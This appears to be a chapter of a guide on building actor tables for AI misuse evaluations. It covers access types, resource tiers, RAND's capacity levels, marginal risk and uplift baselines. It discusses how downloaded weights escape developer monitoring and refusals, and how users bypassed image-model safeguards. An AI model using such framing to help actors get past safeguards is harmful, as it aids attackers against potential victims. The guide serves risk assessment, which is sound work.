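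Someone acting under blackmail also belongs in the table. OASIS defines coercion as being forced to act on someone else's behalf, and notes that the person acts out of fear of a loss, not for personal gain. A nurse who copies patient records because a criminal threatens her family still does it on purpose. The criminal chooses the target and decides what counts as success, but the nurse has the skill and access, so the row needs information about both people.

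People who cause harm by accident are not threat actors in a misuse evaluation, because misuse means causing harm on purpose. STIX does include them, with the example of a well-meaning employee who harms the organisation through distraction or poor training. This suits a standard that helps organisations respond to incidents, whatever the cause. In a misuse evaluation, if this employee opens a fraudulent email, he appears in the sender's pathway. If he deletes patient records while using an AI tool carelessly, the case belongs in a separate assessment of accidents.

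The inexperienced user who accidentally makes a self-spreading exploit doesn't fit either category well. He meant no harm, but he or someone else could later decide to use the exploit. Evaluators can add a row for a person who finds such a program and uses it deliberately. They can also give the model ordinary programming tasks and count how often it produces working attack software that nobody requested.

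## Specifying access and resources

Actor tables often combine three kinds of access: to the AI system, to the target or restricted materials, and to skilled people. Each needs its own line, since an actor can gain or lose one without the others changing. For example, a dismissed hospital administrator and a current one may have the same skills, but only the current one has a working password. Listing both under "ordinary consumer account" would be accurate but would hide this difference, because the entry describes only their access to an AI model.

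### Three kinds of access

Access to the AI system means how the actor reaches the model. Someone who uses a public app is subject to the developer's safeguards, and the developer can close their account. A programming interface lets the actor's own software send requests, so one person can make thousands, though the developer can still monitor them. In a verified-user programme, the developer checks who people are before giving them a model that it withholds from the public. Zhang notes that Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in 2026 because of concerns about cyberattacks. An actor who downloads a model's weights (its parameters) can run it entirely outside the developer's control. An insider, such as one of the developer's employees, may be able to use a model before its release or without its safeguards.

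Zhang draws the main dividing line at the public release of the weights. Before release, a developer can update its filters, monitor how people use the model, cut off individual users or shut down the service. An entry for downloadable weights therefore stays true permanently, but an entry for a public app needs a date because the developer may later tighten or loosen the safeguards.

Access to the target or to restricted materials can come from a password, a job in a laboratory, or a supplier who doesn't vet buyers. An actor can use a model to learn what a controlled chemical is for, but someone still has to obtain it.

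Access to skilled people covers anyone who would help the actor, whether a colleague, a friend or a hired specialist. The table should list this access separately from the actor's own skill because helpers can refuse, charge money or go to the police.

### One administrator with different access

In the invented table below, the administrator wants to disrupt the hospital that dismissed him. The top row gives his starting position, and each later row changes one kind of access.

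| What changes | His access | Without the model | What the model could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Public chat app with safeguards; no hospital account; no skilled helpers | Knows which systems the hospital depends on, but can't get into the network | Advice on getting in, where the model doesn't refuse |
| AI system | Open-weight model on a rented machine | The same | The same kind of advice without refusals, and no developer watching |
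| Target | An old account that the hospital forgot to close | Can log in and disrupt his former department | Help reaching systems outside that department |
| Skilled people | A friend who tests network security for a living | Can probably get in, but only when the friend has time | Faster work, but little knowledge that the friend lacks |

The forgotten account and the helpful friend both improve what he can do without the model. If evaluators kept the baseline from the top row, they would credit the model with getting him into a network he could have entered anyway. Switching to an open-weight model changes how much of the model's ability he can use, but it does not change the baseline unless the comparator already includes that model.

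One kind of access sometimes leads to another. If the friend knows someone who sells stolen passwords, the administrator also gains access to the target. Evaluators should record that this access depends on the friend, because the administrator would lose both kinds of access if the friend backed out.

### When "no access" expires

If a developer offers its strongest cyber model only to vetted security companies, evaluators could correctly write "no access" in the administrator's row. The entry would become wrong if the developer opened the model to everyone, a vetted user lent the administrator an account, or an open-weight model caught up. Nobody can predict whether a vetted user will lend an account, but several organisations measure how quickly open-weight models catch up.

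In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index of general capability, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate of the average lag was three months.

The lag looks somewhat longer for cyberattacks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that was the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested on cyber tasks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In simulated networks, where a model must carry out a multi-step attack by itself, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months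 earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

The newest figure, from 16 October 2026, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings. It puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber capabilities. This is towards the upper end of AISI's range, so it gives no sign that the gap has continued to narrow.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier depend heavily on the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier across five domains (CAISI, 2026). On AISI's short cyber tasks, the same model was only five months behind. But in one of AISI's simulated networks, it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even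 then. AISI gives less weight to its network results because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders responding to the attack.

AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities, and the gap between open-weight and closed models may be much smaller in biology. Zhang cites a test that OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biology questions relevant to weapons. An evaluator working on biology therefore shouldn't assume that a new capability will stay out of reach for several months.

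A "no access" entry should have a review date, and it is safer to base that date on the short end of the lag range. For a closed model released on 1 October 2026, a four-month lag would end on 1 February 2027 and a seven-month lag on 1 May. Checking in February takes little time if nothing has changed, but waiting until May could leave a wrong entry in place for three months. The date is a reminder to check rather than a forecast, and AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

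The actor also has to be able to run the model. The best open-weight models usually need expensive machines, which a group can rent. Someone who will use only a home computer has to wait for a smaller model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. The group and the home user may therefore need different review dates for the same closed model.

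### Zhang's six attributes

An actor who can download a model may still fail to get it running, or may get good advice from the model but lack the money to follow it. An actor table therefore needs to describe each actor's resources as well as their access. Zhang divides resources into six attributes with 29 tiers in total.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
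| Technical sophistication with AI | Prompts existing services | Runs a model independently | Builds tools and automated workflows around models | Changes a model's weights | Does what specialists thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Knows the concepts; can follow a protocol | Some specific expertise; can plan an approach | Carries out the work and solves problems alone | Intuitive mastery; highly innovative |
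| Organisational capacity | 1–4 people who share all the work | 4–12 people, informal leadership | 12–30 people, defined roles | 30–100 people, central command | 100 or more; keeps its knowledge when members leave |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available | Restricted or institutional | Purpose-built and under the actor's control | Large facilities that the actor can sustain | None |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1m | $1m–$10m | Over $10m |
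| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | 1–7 days | 1 week–1 month | 1–6 months | Over 6 months |

Zhang took the boundaries for money and time from records of real attacks. He derived the other four attributes mainly from existing theories, so their tiers are categories that seem sensible rather than measurements of how attackers differ.

The technical sophistication tiers were adapted from the skill levels in STIX and checked against AI courses. They describe skill with AI, which a person can have without knowing anything about the planned harm. This skill is separate from access, though the two are easy to confuse. Changing a model's weights takes an expert, but someone at the second tier may be able to use weights that a fourth-tier expert has already changed and shared.

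The knowledge tiers combine a five-stage account of how people acquire skills with research on tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to put into words. The tiers work poorly for someone whose practical and theoretical knowledge are at different levels. The technician described earlier, with ten years of laboratory routine and little theory, can carry out procedures at the fourth tier but cannot plan a new approach, a third-tier ability. Evaluators should record both facts instead of assigning an average tier.

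The organisational tiers rest on better evidence, but it covers only terrorist groups. They draw on work by Kilberg, who sorted 254 cases from a terrorism database covering 1970 to 2007 by whether a group had leaders, specialised roles and central command. Online criminals may organise themselves differently. Zhang gives no source for his headcount ranges, and neighbouring ranges share a number, so a group of four fits two tiers and should be placed by its structure. It belongs in the first tier if its members share all the work, or in the second if they follow an informal leader.

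Infrastructure means what the actor can already use, not what they could buy. A student with a key to a university laboratory is in the second tier because the university can take the key back, while someone who owns a laboratory is in the third. Zhang borrows this distinction from the Diamond Model of intrusions, which separates equipment that attackers own from equipment that belongs to an intermediary.

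#### The evidence on money

The financial tiers draw mainly on Oftedal's study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Zhang adds larger cases, including the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Conti ransomware group, which he places between $1m and $10m. He calls the top tier preliminary because so few attackers have spent that much.

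These sums measure different things. The figure for 11 September is the cost of one operation, while Conti's is the group's reported spending on salaries, tools and services in a year. Both also record what attackers spent, although the attribute is supposed to show what an actor could afford. A rich person who carried out a cheap attack would look poor in this data.

What a given sum buys also changes quickly. AISI estimated the cost of one long run in a simulated network at $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those prices, an actor with $1,000 could afford 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek, although DeepSeek got less far per run. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each, which is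 the boundary between Zhang's two lowest tiers. A table should therefore record the actor's budget in dollars alongside the tier, so that evaluators can recalculate what it buys when prices fall.

#### The evidence on time

For physical attacks, Zhang used the American Terrorism Study, which covers 1980 to 2016. Only 272 of its 1,360 cases contained usable timing information. Those cases may not represent the rest, because investigators can probably reconstruct some kinds of preparation more easily than others. About 5% of the plots took less than a day to plan, and a fifth took no more than ten days.

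Zhang gives inconsistent figures for the interquartile range, the middle half of the plots. He states it as 20 to 95 days, but he also divides the plots into quarters at 20, 95 and 285 days, which would make the range about 20 to 285. The difference matters for the highest tier, which starts at six months. If the cut points are right, at least a quarter of the plots belong in that tier, which groups a seven-month plan with one that took three years.

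For cyberattacks, Zhang relied on dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before someone detects the intrusion. In Mandiant's data for 2025, the median was 14 days. About 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less, and about 12% lasted more than six months.

Dwell time is a poor substitute for planning time. The count starts when the attacker gets in, so it omits any months spent choosing a target and preparing tools. It also depends on how quickly the defenders notice. If two attackers each prepare for five months, and one hospital notices the intrusion in three days while the other takes three months, their dwell times will differ by a factor of about thirty. Zhang acknowledges that the terrorism data covers preparation and the Mandiant data covers the intrusion, and he treats both as rough proxies. He added the two shortest tiers partly because AI may speed attacks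 up, which is a reasonable precaution, though neither dataset supports it.

#### Using the tiers

Zhang's sample profiles show how easy it is to assign an actor to the wrong tier. He places his radicalised graduate researcher in the second tier for AI skills, which means she runs her own models, but describes her as having little experience beyond basic consumer products. That description seems to fit the first tier. He places his criminal gang in the third tier, which he defines by ownership and control, even though the gang rents its infrastructure. A sentence of explanation beside each tier would let a reviewer catch such mismatches.

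The six attributes also lack an entry for access to the AI system. Zhang had less need of one because he wrote mainly for developers of open-weight models, who can assume that anyone may download the model. The omission matters for a closed model, because two people with identical tiers can get different results if one has a public account and the other is in a verified-user programme. The attributes cover the other two kinds of access better. Infrastructure includes privileged access to computer systems and regulated materials, organisational capacity covers colleagues, and financial capacity covers people the actor could hire.

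### RAND's five levels

A single overall level is quicker to fill in than six attributes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on how companies can stop attackers from stealing a model's parameters, contains the best-known scale of this kind. RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of "operational capacity" (OC), comparing each to a team with a certain size, budget and amount of time for one operation.

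| Level | Team | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person broadly capable in information security | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals | Up to $1m | Several months |
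| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several relevant professions | Up to $10m | A year |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Up to $1bn | Years |

The names are only examples, and the definitions override them. A criminal gang with two members and $5,000 isn't OC3 just because it is a gang. The levels also differ in what attackers start with, from no equipment of their own at OC1 to infrastructure that a state has built up over decades at OC5. Budgets can therefore understate the strength of states. RAND points out that a state that already has its tools pays much less for the next attack than someone who has to develop them.

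RAND's scale separates the strongest attackers better than Zhang's does. Zhang's top financial tier includes both a $20m operation and a $1bn one, and a year-long operation falls in the same time tier as a decade-long one. His tiers are more useful for weaker attackers, where they can distinguish a lone attacker with one day from one with a week.

Attackers vary in money, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access to the organisation. RAND combined these into one scale so that companies could match stronger security to stronger attackers, and it defined each level to include all the capabilities of the levels below. This simplification is sensible for designing defences, because a company that can stop OC4 should also be able to stop OC2. RAND has since reused the five levels in a report on a similar problem, protecting the research insights behind AI models.

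A thief has to break into an AI company, but a misuser may need only a subscription. RAND left the misuse of legitimate programming interfaces outside its scope. The expertise at the lower levels of its scale is in information security, so a microbiologist has no obvious place there. The existing access RAND considered is access to the AI company, not to a hospital network or a controlled chemical.

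The people who gain most from a model may be poor at stealing its weights. In its September 2025 policy, which Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind expects actors with low to medium resources to get the most help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but considers them unlikely to threaten its model weights as seriously as an OC3 group would. A developer that ranked its misuse concerns by OC level could therefore put those actors near the bottom.

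### Choosing between one level and six attributes

One overall level is enough when the actor's resources rise and fall together and the harm is the kind of cyberattack RAND had in mind. Murray and colleagues use the levels this way, for example in a ransomware scenario with an OC3 attacker and an infrastructure attack with an OC4 attacker. They aim to estimate harm across whole classes of attack, and the available data may support only a rough idea of the attacker's strength at that scale.

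Evaluators need to list attributes separately when an actor is strong in one respect and weak in another. Zhang's graduate researcher has specialist training, a university laboratory and several months, but less than $1,000 and no helpers. She seems to fit OC1 by budget and OC3 by time, and the scale doesn't include her main strength, microbiology. Any single level would therefore misrepresent at least one of these attributes.

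The same difficulty arises within a single level, OC3, which includes both a professional gang and a disgruntled employee. When RAND's experts rated how feasible various attacks were for each level, they based each score on the member of the level who was best at that attack. The score for misusing a company login might be based on the employee's ability, and the score for finding a software flaw on the gang's. This is prudent for a company that has to keep both out. But if evaluators treated the scores as a description of one attacker, they would be testing for someone with both the employee's login and the gang's programmers, and such an attacker may not exist.

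Zhang's detailed tiers, however, allow 12,500 combinations, and nobody can test more than a few of them. Evaluators can use an overall level to sort a long list of candidate actors, then fill in the six attributes only for those they intend to test. Sorting by level could miss someone like the graduate researcher, so evaluators should check whether a low-level actor has any single unusually strong resource before dropping them.

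Evaluators who aren't sure of a tier can enter a range. Zhang gives the example of T1–T3, which stands for any time horizon up to a month. If the administrator might give up after a day or keep going for four weeks, evaluators can enter a range for time and still enter single tiers for his budget and skills if they know those well.

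## Establishing what the actor can do without AI

Two evaluators can agree about an actor's money, skills and access but disagree about what the actor can do without AI because they are using different comparators. One may picture someone with a search engine, and the other someone who already uses last year's models.

### Choosing the comparator

Suppose a small-time fraudster who uses a new open-weight model succeeds in 30% of attempts at a certain kind of fraud. The table shows the uplift an evaluator would report with each of four comparators. All the figures are invented.

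| Comparator | Success rate | Uplift from the new model | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI and no internet | 5% | 6 times, or 25 percentage points | How far the model helps someone who has only their own knowledge |
| Internet search | 10% | 3 times, or 20 points | How far the model improves on searching |
| Developer's previous model, safeguards on | 20% | 1.5 times, or 10 points | How much changed between two releases |
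| Existing open-weight model | 25% | 1.2 times, or 5 points | How far the model improves on what anyone can already download |

Depending on the comparator, the company could truthfully report that its model tripled the fraudster's success rate or raised it by a fifth. For a release decision, the best comparator is whatever the actor would use if the company held the new model back, which depends on the access entry. A fraudster who already runs open-weight models would keep using the existing one, so the new model adds 5 points. Someone who can't run a model might fall back on search, but he couldn't use the new model either unless another company offered it as an app.

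The developer's previous model is a convenient baseline because the developer already has its test results. But it can be a poor baseline if the developer offered that model only to vetted customers and the actor never had access to it.

Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, so evaluators who use a search-only comparator have to block these answers or record that participants could see them.

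### Marginal risk as a procedure

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), it followed an earlier policy brief that urged people to judge open models against closed models or older technologies. Without that comparison, people could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. For example, an open-weight model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so could the internet.

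The procedure has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including the possible actors and their resources.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The third step matters to the baseline because a scam email has to get past spam filters whether a person or a model wrote it. If evaluators measure the fraudster's success without filters, they will overstate what he can do in both columns, and they may credit the model with extra emails that no victim would see.

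Kapoor and colleagues tried the procedure on two harms. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use similar ones to find and fix the flaws first. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made them with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 such images of women. But open models allowed people with no editing skill to make images of a particular person, and users could easily get around the safeguards. A skilled editor gained much less than a beginner, which is a good reason to give them separate rows.

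In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with open models. By October 2026, an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks, as Epoch AI's result with the Firefox browser showed. An actor table that repeated the 2024 conclusion today would therefore have an obsolete baseline.

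Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. They argued that these six weren't enough on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not claim that the studies were wrong.

NIST applies the same approach to both closed and open models. In its January 2025 draft, it points out that marginal risk varies between actors. Someone with a professional laboratory may already be likely to succeed in some scenarios, so a model would make less difference to them.

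In its first draft, NIST asked developers to compare a model with the alternatives available to an actor, but didn't use the term "marginal risk". Commenting on that draft, the Frontier Model Forum (2024) asked NIST to clarify whether it meant marginal risk, and supported using marginal risk for weapons of mass destruction and other major threats to public safety. The Forum thought absolute risk might suit some other harms better. With biased output, for example, it matters more whether a system is biased at all than whether it is more biased than the alternatives.

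The second draft uses the term, but NIST appears not to have finished the guidance. In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the draft, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, listed no step after comments closed in March 2025.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A comparator also needs a date. Evaluators can use a fixed baseline, comparing every later model with the tools of a particular year, or a moving baseline, comparing each model with whatever is available at the time of the test.

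Fixed and moving baselines can give very different impressions of the same history. Suppose the fraudster starts with search and a 10% success rate, and five successive open-weight releases each multiply that rate by 1.2. With the fifth, which is the existing open-weight model in the table, he succeeds about 25% of the time (10% × 1.2⁵). The new model is the sixth and takes him to 30%. If every developer had promised to hold back any model that doubled the fraudster's success, they could have released all six under a moving baseline, but under a fixed baseline they would have had to hold back the fourth, which took him to about 21%.

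The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual accumulation "risk creep". It can go unnoticed partly because small increases are hard to measure. A trial would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 30% at the usual level of statistical significance. It would need about 60 in each group to detect a rise from 10% to 30% with the same reliability.

The Forum's members disagreed about the baseline in June 2025, as their biology thresholds already showed. Anthropic used its 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before considering safeguards. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta used moving baselines. Microsoft's included existing open-weight models, and Meta's included other companies' most advanced models.

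A fixed baseline gives a company a consistent standard, and its competitors can't lower that standard by releasing risky models. But the Forum warns that a fixed baseline could put a careful company at a disadvantage, and that companies may not keep to it unless the whole industry does. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If better conventional software raised the fraudster's success rate with search from 10% to 15%, an evaluator using the old baseline would wrongly attribute those 5 percentage points to the model.

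Old baselines are also difficult to measure again, since nobody can give a control group the internet as it was in, say, 2021. Kapoor and colleagues write that developers regularly retire closed models, which makes earlier research hard to reproduce. An evaluator who wants to keep a particular year's AI as a comparator should therefore choose an open-weight model and save a copy.

The case for a moving baseline is strongest when a company is considering a single release. If the fraudster can already download a model that gives him a 25% chance of success, withholding a new one that would give him 30% prevents only a 5-point increase. But every earlier developer could have made the same argument, and together their releases raised his chance from 10% to 30%. The argument is particularly weak when the existing model came from the same company, which would then be citing its own last release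 to justify the next. A careless competitor can also raise the baseline for everybody.

Some companies measure capability against a fixed baseline but let their safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's biology threshold used the tools of 2021 as its baseline, yet its policy let it adjust its safeguards if another company had released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce any change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google said that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

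An actor table should record both the fixed and the moving baseline where evaluators have the resources to measure them. The moving baseline is more useful for deciding whether to release a particular model, while the fixed baseline is better for judging whether actors have become dangerous enough that companies need stronger safeguards or potential victims need better protection.

Multiplying the uplift from successive releases is a poor substitute for testing against the old comparator again when the figures are uncertain, even if it saves money. If the true uplift from each of five releases could be anywhere between 1.1 and 1.3 times, the total could be anywhere between 1.6 and 3.7 times.

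### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested versions it had adapted to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's performance in biology with that of OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

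OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, so comparing gpt-oss with o3 helped show whether gpt-oss had reached that level. On average, gpt-oss scored lower than o3. Comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models was closer to a comparison with an actor's baseline, because anyone could already download those models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology evaluations, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

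There were exceptions. On a new test of troubleshooting laboratory work, gpt-oss did significantly better than all three open-weight models. In four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the adapted versions scored on average about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so its comparison with "existing" models was already slightly out of date when OpenAI published it.

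Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added only a small marginal risk, though they describe the results as noisy. They had not adapted the other open-weight models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what an actor could already do. A fairer comparison would probably have shown an even smaller uplift, which supports their conclusion. If they had found a large uplift, the underestimate would have been a reason to doubt it.

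The researchers, whose results had just helped OpenAI decide to release a model, also warn developers not to rely on marginal risk alone. A series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High capability or beyond, even if no single release was a clear jump. The Forum has the same worry about risk creep.

Benchmark scores like these help evaluators choose an existing model as the comparator. They don't show how often a person using that model would succeed, so the baseline entry still needs evidence about people. A model that scores 5 points higher on troubleshooting questions may raise an actor's chance of success by much less than 5 points, or not at all if the actor's obstacle is something else.

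### Evidence for the entry

NIST recommends consulting records of past incidents. An incident shows that someone with certain resources managed to do something at a certain date. The records rarely show how often such people succeed, because they seldom include failed attempts. For example, 12 successful frauds would be a 20% success rate if there were 60 attempts, but 1% if there were 1,200. In recent incidents, the attackers may also have used AI, so evaluators should leave these out of a no-AI baseline unless investigators know what tools the attackers had. NIST also encourages developers to work with government agencies, which hold some of the most useful information about attackers and past cases.

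Evaluators can check whether an entry is plausible by comparing it with the costs and durations of past operations, such as those Zhang used for his tiers. If similar operations took months, an evaluator who gives a lone actor a good chance of success in a weekend needs to justify that estimate. But the attackers in those operations may have spent far more than they needed to, and records of successful operations omit people who spent just as much and failed.

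For tasks that people can safely attempt, the control group in an uplift trial gives more direct evidence. This group attempts the task without the model, as in the trials with novices in biology. Its members should resemble the actor and have the same task and time limit as the participants who get the model. A paid volunteer may still give up on a tedious task that a determined criminal would finish, and some volunteers may secretly use AI on their phones. If the trial covers only one step, the control group's success rate is an upper limit for the whole pathway, because completing the pathway requires completing that step.

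A control group also can't show how many people would try an attack, since everyone in it has been asked to. NIST notes that how difficult an attack looks may put some people off. Evaluators could measure a 10% success rate for such people even though they would never attempt the attack without AI. The table should therefore record the expected number of attempts separately from the success rate.

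Developers sometimes measure experts instead of people who resemble the actor. For its troubleshooting test, OpenAI recruited 12 biologists with PhDs and used the 80th percentile of their scores as its benchmark. That score is a demanding standard for a model, but using it as the actor's baseline would overstate what most of those experts could do, and would overstate a novice's ability even more.

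When nobody can run a suitable test, evaluators have to rely on expert judgement. NIST suggests structured approaches such as the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. It advises including both scientific and security experts, and recording where they disagree. Experts can still misjudge what beginners can do, because they have forgotten which steps they once found difficult.

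Readers can also mistake expert judgement for measurement if nobody labels it. OpenAI had no human results for its cyber tests of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected that a security professional could complete all the simulated networks and most of the shorter challenges, and they say plainly that this is an expectation. They may well be right, but an evaluator who copied it into a table as "professional baseline: 100%" would be presenting it as a measured result.

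### Why money and theory aren't enough

The history of weapons programmes suggests that an actor's baseline shouldn't be inferred from its budget and education, even though these are easier to specify than practical skill. Aum Shinrikyo, which also made sarin, tried to develop biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had plenty of money and several members with scientific training, but its biological attacks caused no known deaths. Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied state programmes as well as Aum Shinrikyo, argues that such work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and from experienced colleagues. Money and theoretical knowledge did not make up for a lack of practical skill. Lack of skill doesn't explain every failure, though, because poor organisation and secrecy also held programmes back.

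NIST includes tacit knowledge among the technical barriers that an actor may face. It suggests considering the quality and amount of an actor's research experience, and who could help them. A baseline entry therefore needs more than "PhD in biology". Evaluators should also record whether the actor has done comparable practical work, how recently, and whether they did it unsupervised.

Written tests measure only part of what an actor can do without AI. OpenAI based its troubleshooting questions on procedures that its experts had carried out and that were not available online. Someone who answers such questions well can recognise a mistake in a description of an experiment, but might still make the same mistake in the lab.

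### Recording the baseline as a range

Suppose 3 of the 30 people in a search-only control group succeed at a mock fraud. The best estimate of their success rate is 10%, but the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. If the success rate with the new model is 30%, the uplift could be from 1.1 times to 15 times, even before allowing for uncertainty in the 30%. Recording only "10%" and "3 times" would hide this uncertainty.

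A result of zero needs a range too. If none of 20 participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate a group of 20 would have no successes about one time in twenty. The range matters for measuring uplift because a model that raises the rate to 15% provides a large uplift if the baseline is 0.1%, but almost none if the baseline is 14%.

These ranges allow only for chance, not for the possibility that the participants were less determined than the actor or had easier targets. Evaluators can widen the ranges to allow for this, but they should say how much of the width comes from measurement and how much from judgement.

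When experts disagree, evaluators should find out why before combining their estimates. If two experts give 5% and 15% because they interpret the same evidence differently, "5–15%" is a reasonable entry. But if one gives 2% picturing a recent graduate and the other gives 40% picturing an experienced technician, evaluators should split the row into one for each actor, because a tester would learn very little about either from "2–40%".

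For the fraudster, the finished entry might read as follows:

- **Internet search, AI answers blocked, October 2026:** 2–27%, best estimate 10%. Control group of 30, one weekend each, ordinary spam filters in place.
- **Best open-weight model he can run, October 2026:** 15–35%, best estimate 25%. Expert judgement; no trial yet.
- **Review:** February 2027.

The search figure can serve as a fixed baseline for later models. The open-weight figure will go out of date much sooner, so the entry needs a review after four months.

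## Estimating what the actor can do with AI

The fraudster's 30% success rate with a new model was invented. For a real table, evaluators can look for such figures in trials where people use a model, structured estimates by experts, and records of actual misuse. They also need to decide how the actor would use the model, because someone who asks it questions needs different skills from someone who hands it the whole job.

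### Three ways a model can help

An actor can use a model as a source of knowledge, asking a question or requesting some text or code and doing the rest alone. The actor can also consult the model throughout a task, describing what happened after each attempt and getting advice before trying again. Or the model can carry out the task as an agent. The actor then sets a goal, and software around the model lets it run programs, read the results and choose the next step.

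*A double-edged bleeding edge*, a classification of AI threats by the security company Sophos, similarly arranges cyberattacks along a "gradient of autonomy". At one end, a person uses AI to produce something such as a fake website and then takes over. At the other, the person only sets the goal and AI carries out the attack. One attacker can use AI in several ways. Someone who attacked Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026 used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to write scripts and tools, and Sophos classifies other parts of the campaign as the work of an agent. An actor table should therefore state how the model helps at each step, rather than assign each actor a single type of help.

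When the model only supplies knowledge, the actor needs a lot of skill to know what to ask, recognize wrong answers, and act on correct ones. Working alongside a model also takes skill, because the advice depends on how well the actor describes the problem. An actor using an agent needs much less skill because the agent does the step itself. For steps done on a computer, the agent can often check the result too, for example by seeing whether a program runs.

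In an invented example, an attack has four steps. A beginner completes each step half the time, and an expert completes each one nine times in ten. Without AI, the beginner succeeds in about 6% of attacks (0.5⁴) and the expert in 66% (0.9⁴), so the expert succeeds about ten times as often. An AI agent then becomes available that completes each of the first three steps 80% of the time but can't do the fourth. The beginner uses the agent for those three steps and succeeds in 26% of attacks (0.8³ × 0.5). The expert, who is better than the agent at every step, still succeeds in 66%. The expert now succeeds only about two and a half times as often, although the beginner's own skill hasn't changed.

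The beginner still has to complete the fourth step alone. In biology, the steps an agent can't do are often physical, although equipment can let it do some of them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. Few potential attackers have such a robot, so the access entry should record whether this actor does.

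Building the software around an agent also takes skill, unless someone else has shared a finished version. There is little evidence about how far beginners get with agents. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) is a case study of one newcomer to hacking contests who used an agent tool called CAI. The researchers compared the newcomer's results with those of contestants nationwide who had no such agent, and concluded that the tool gave the newcomer structure, knowledge and confidence. But the newcomer was already a skilled IT professional, so the case is weak evidence of what a complete beginner could do.

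### A trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of AI help with laboratory work, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

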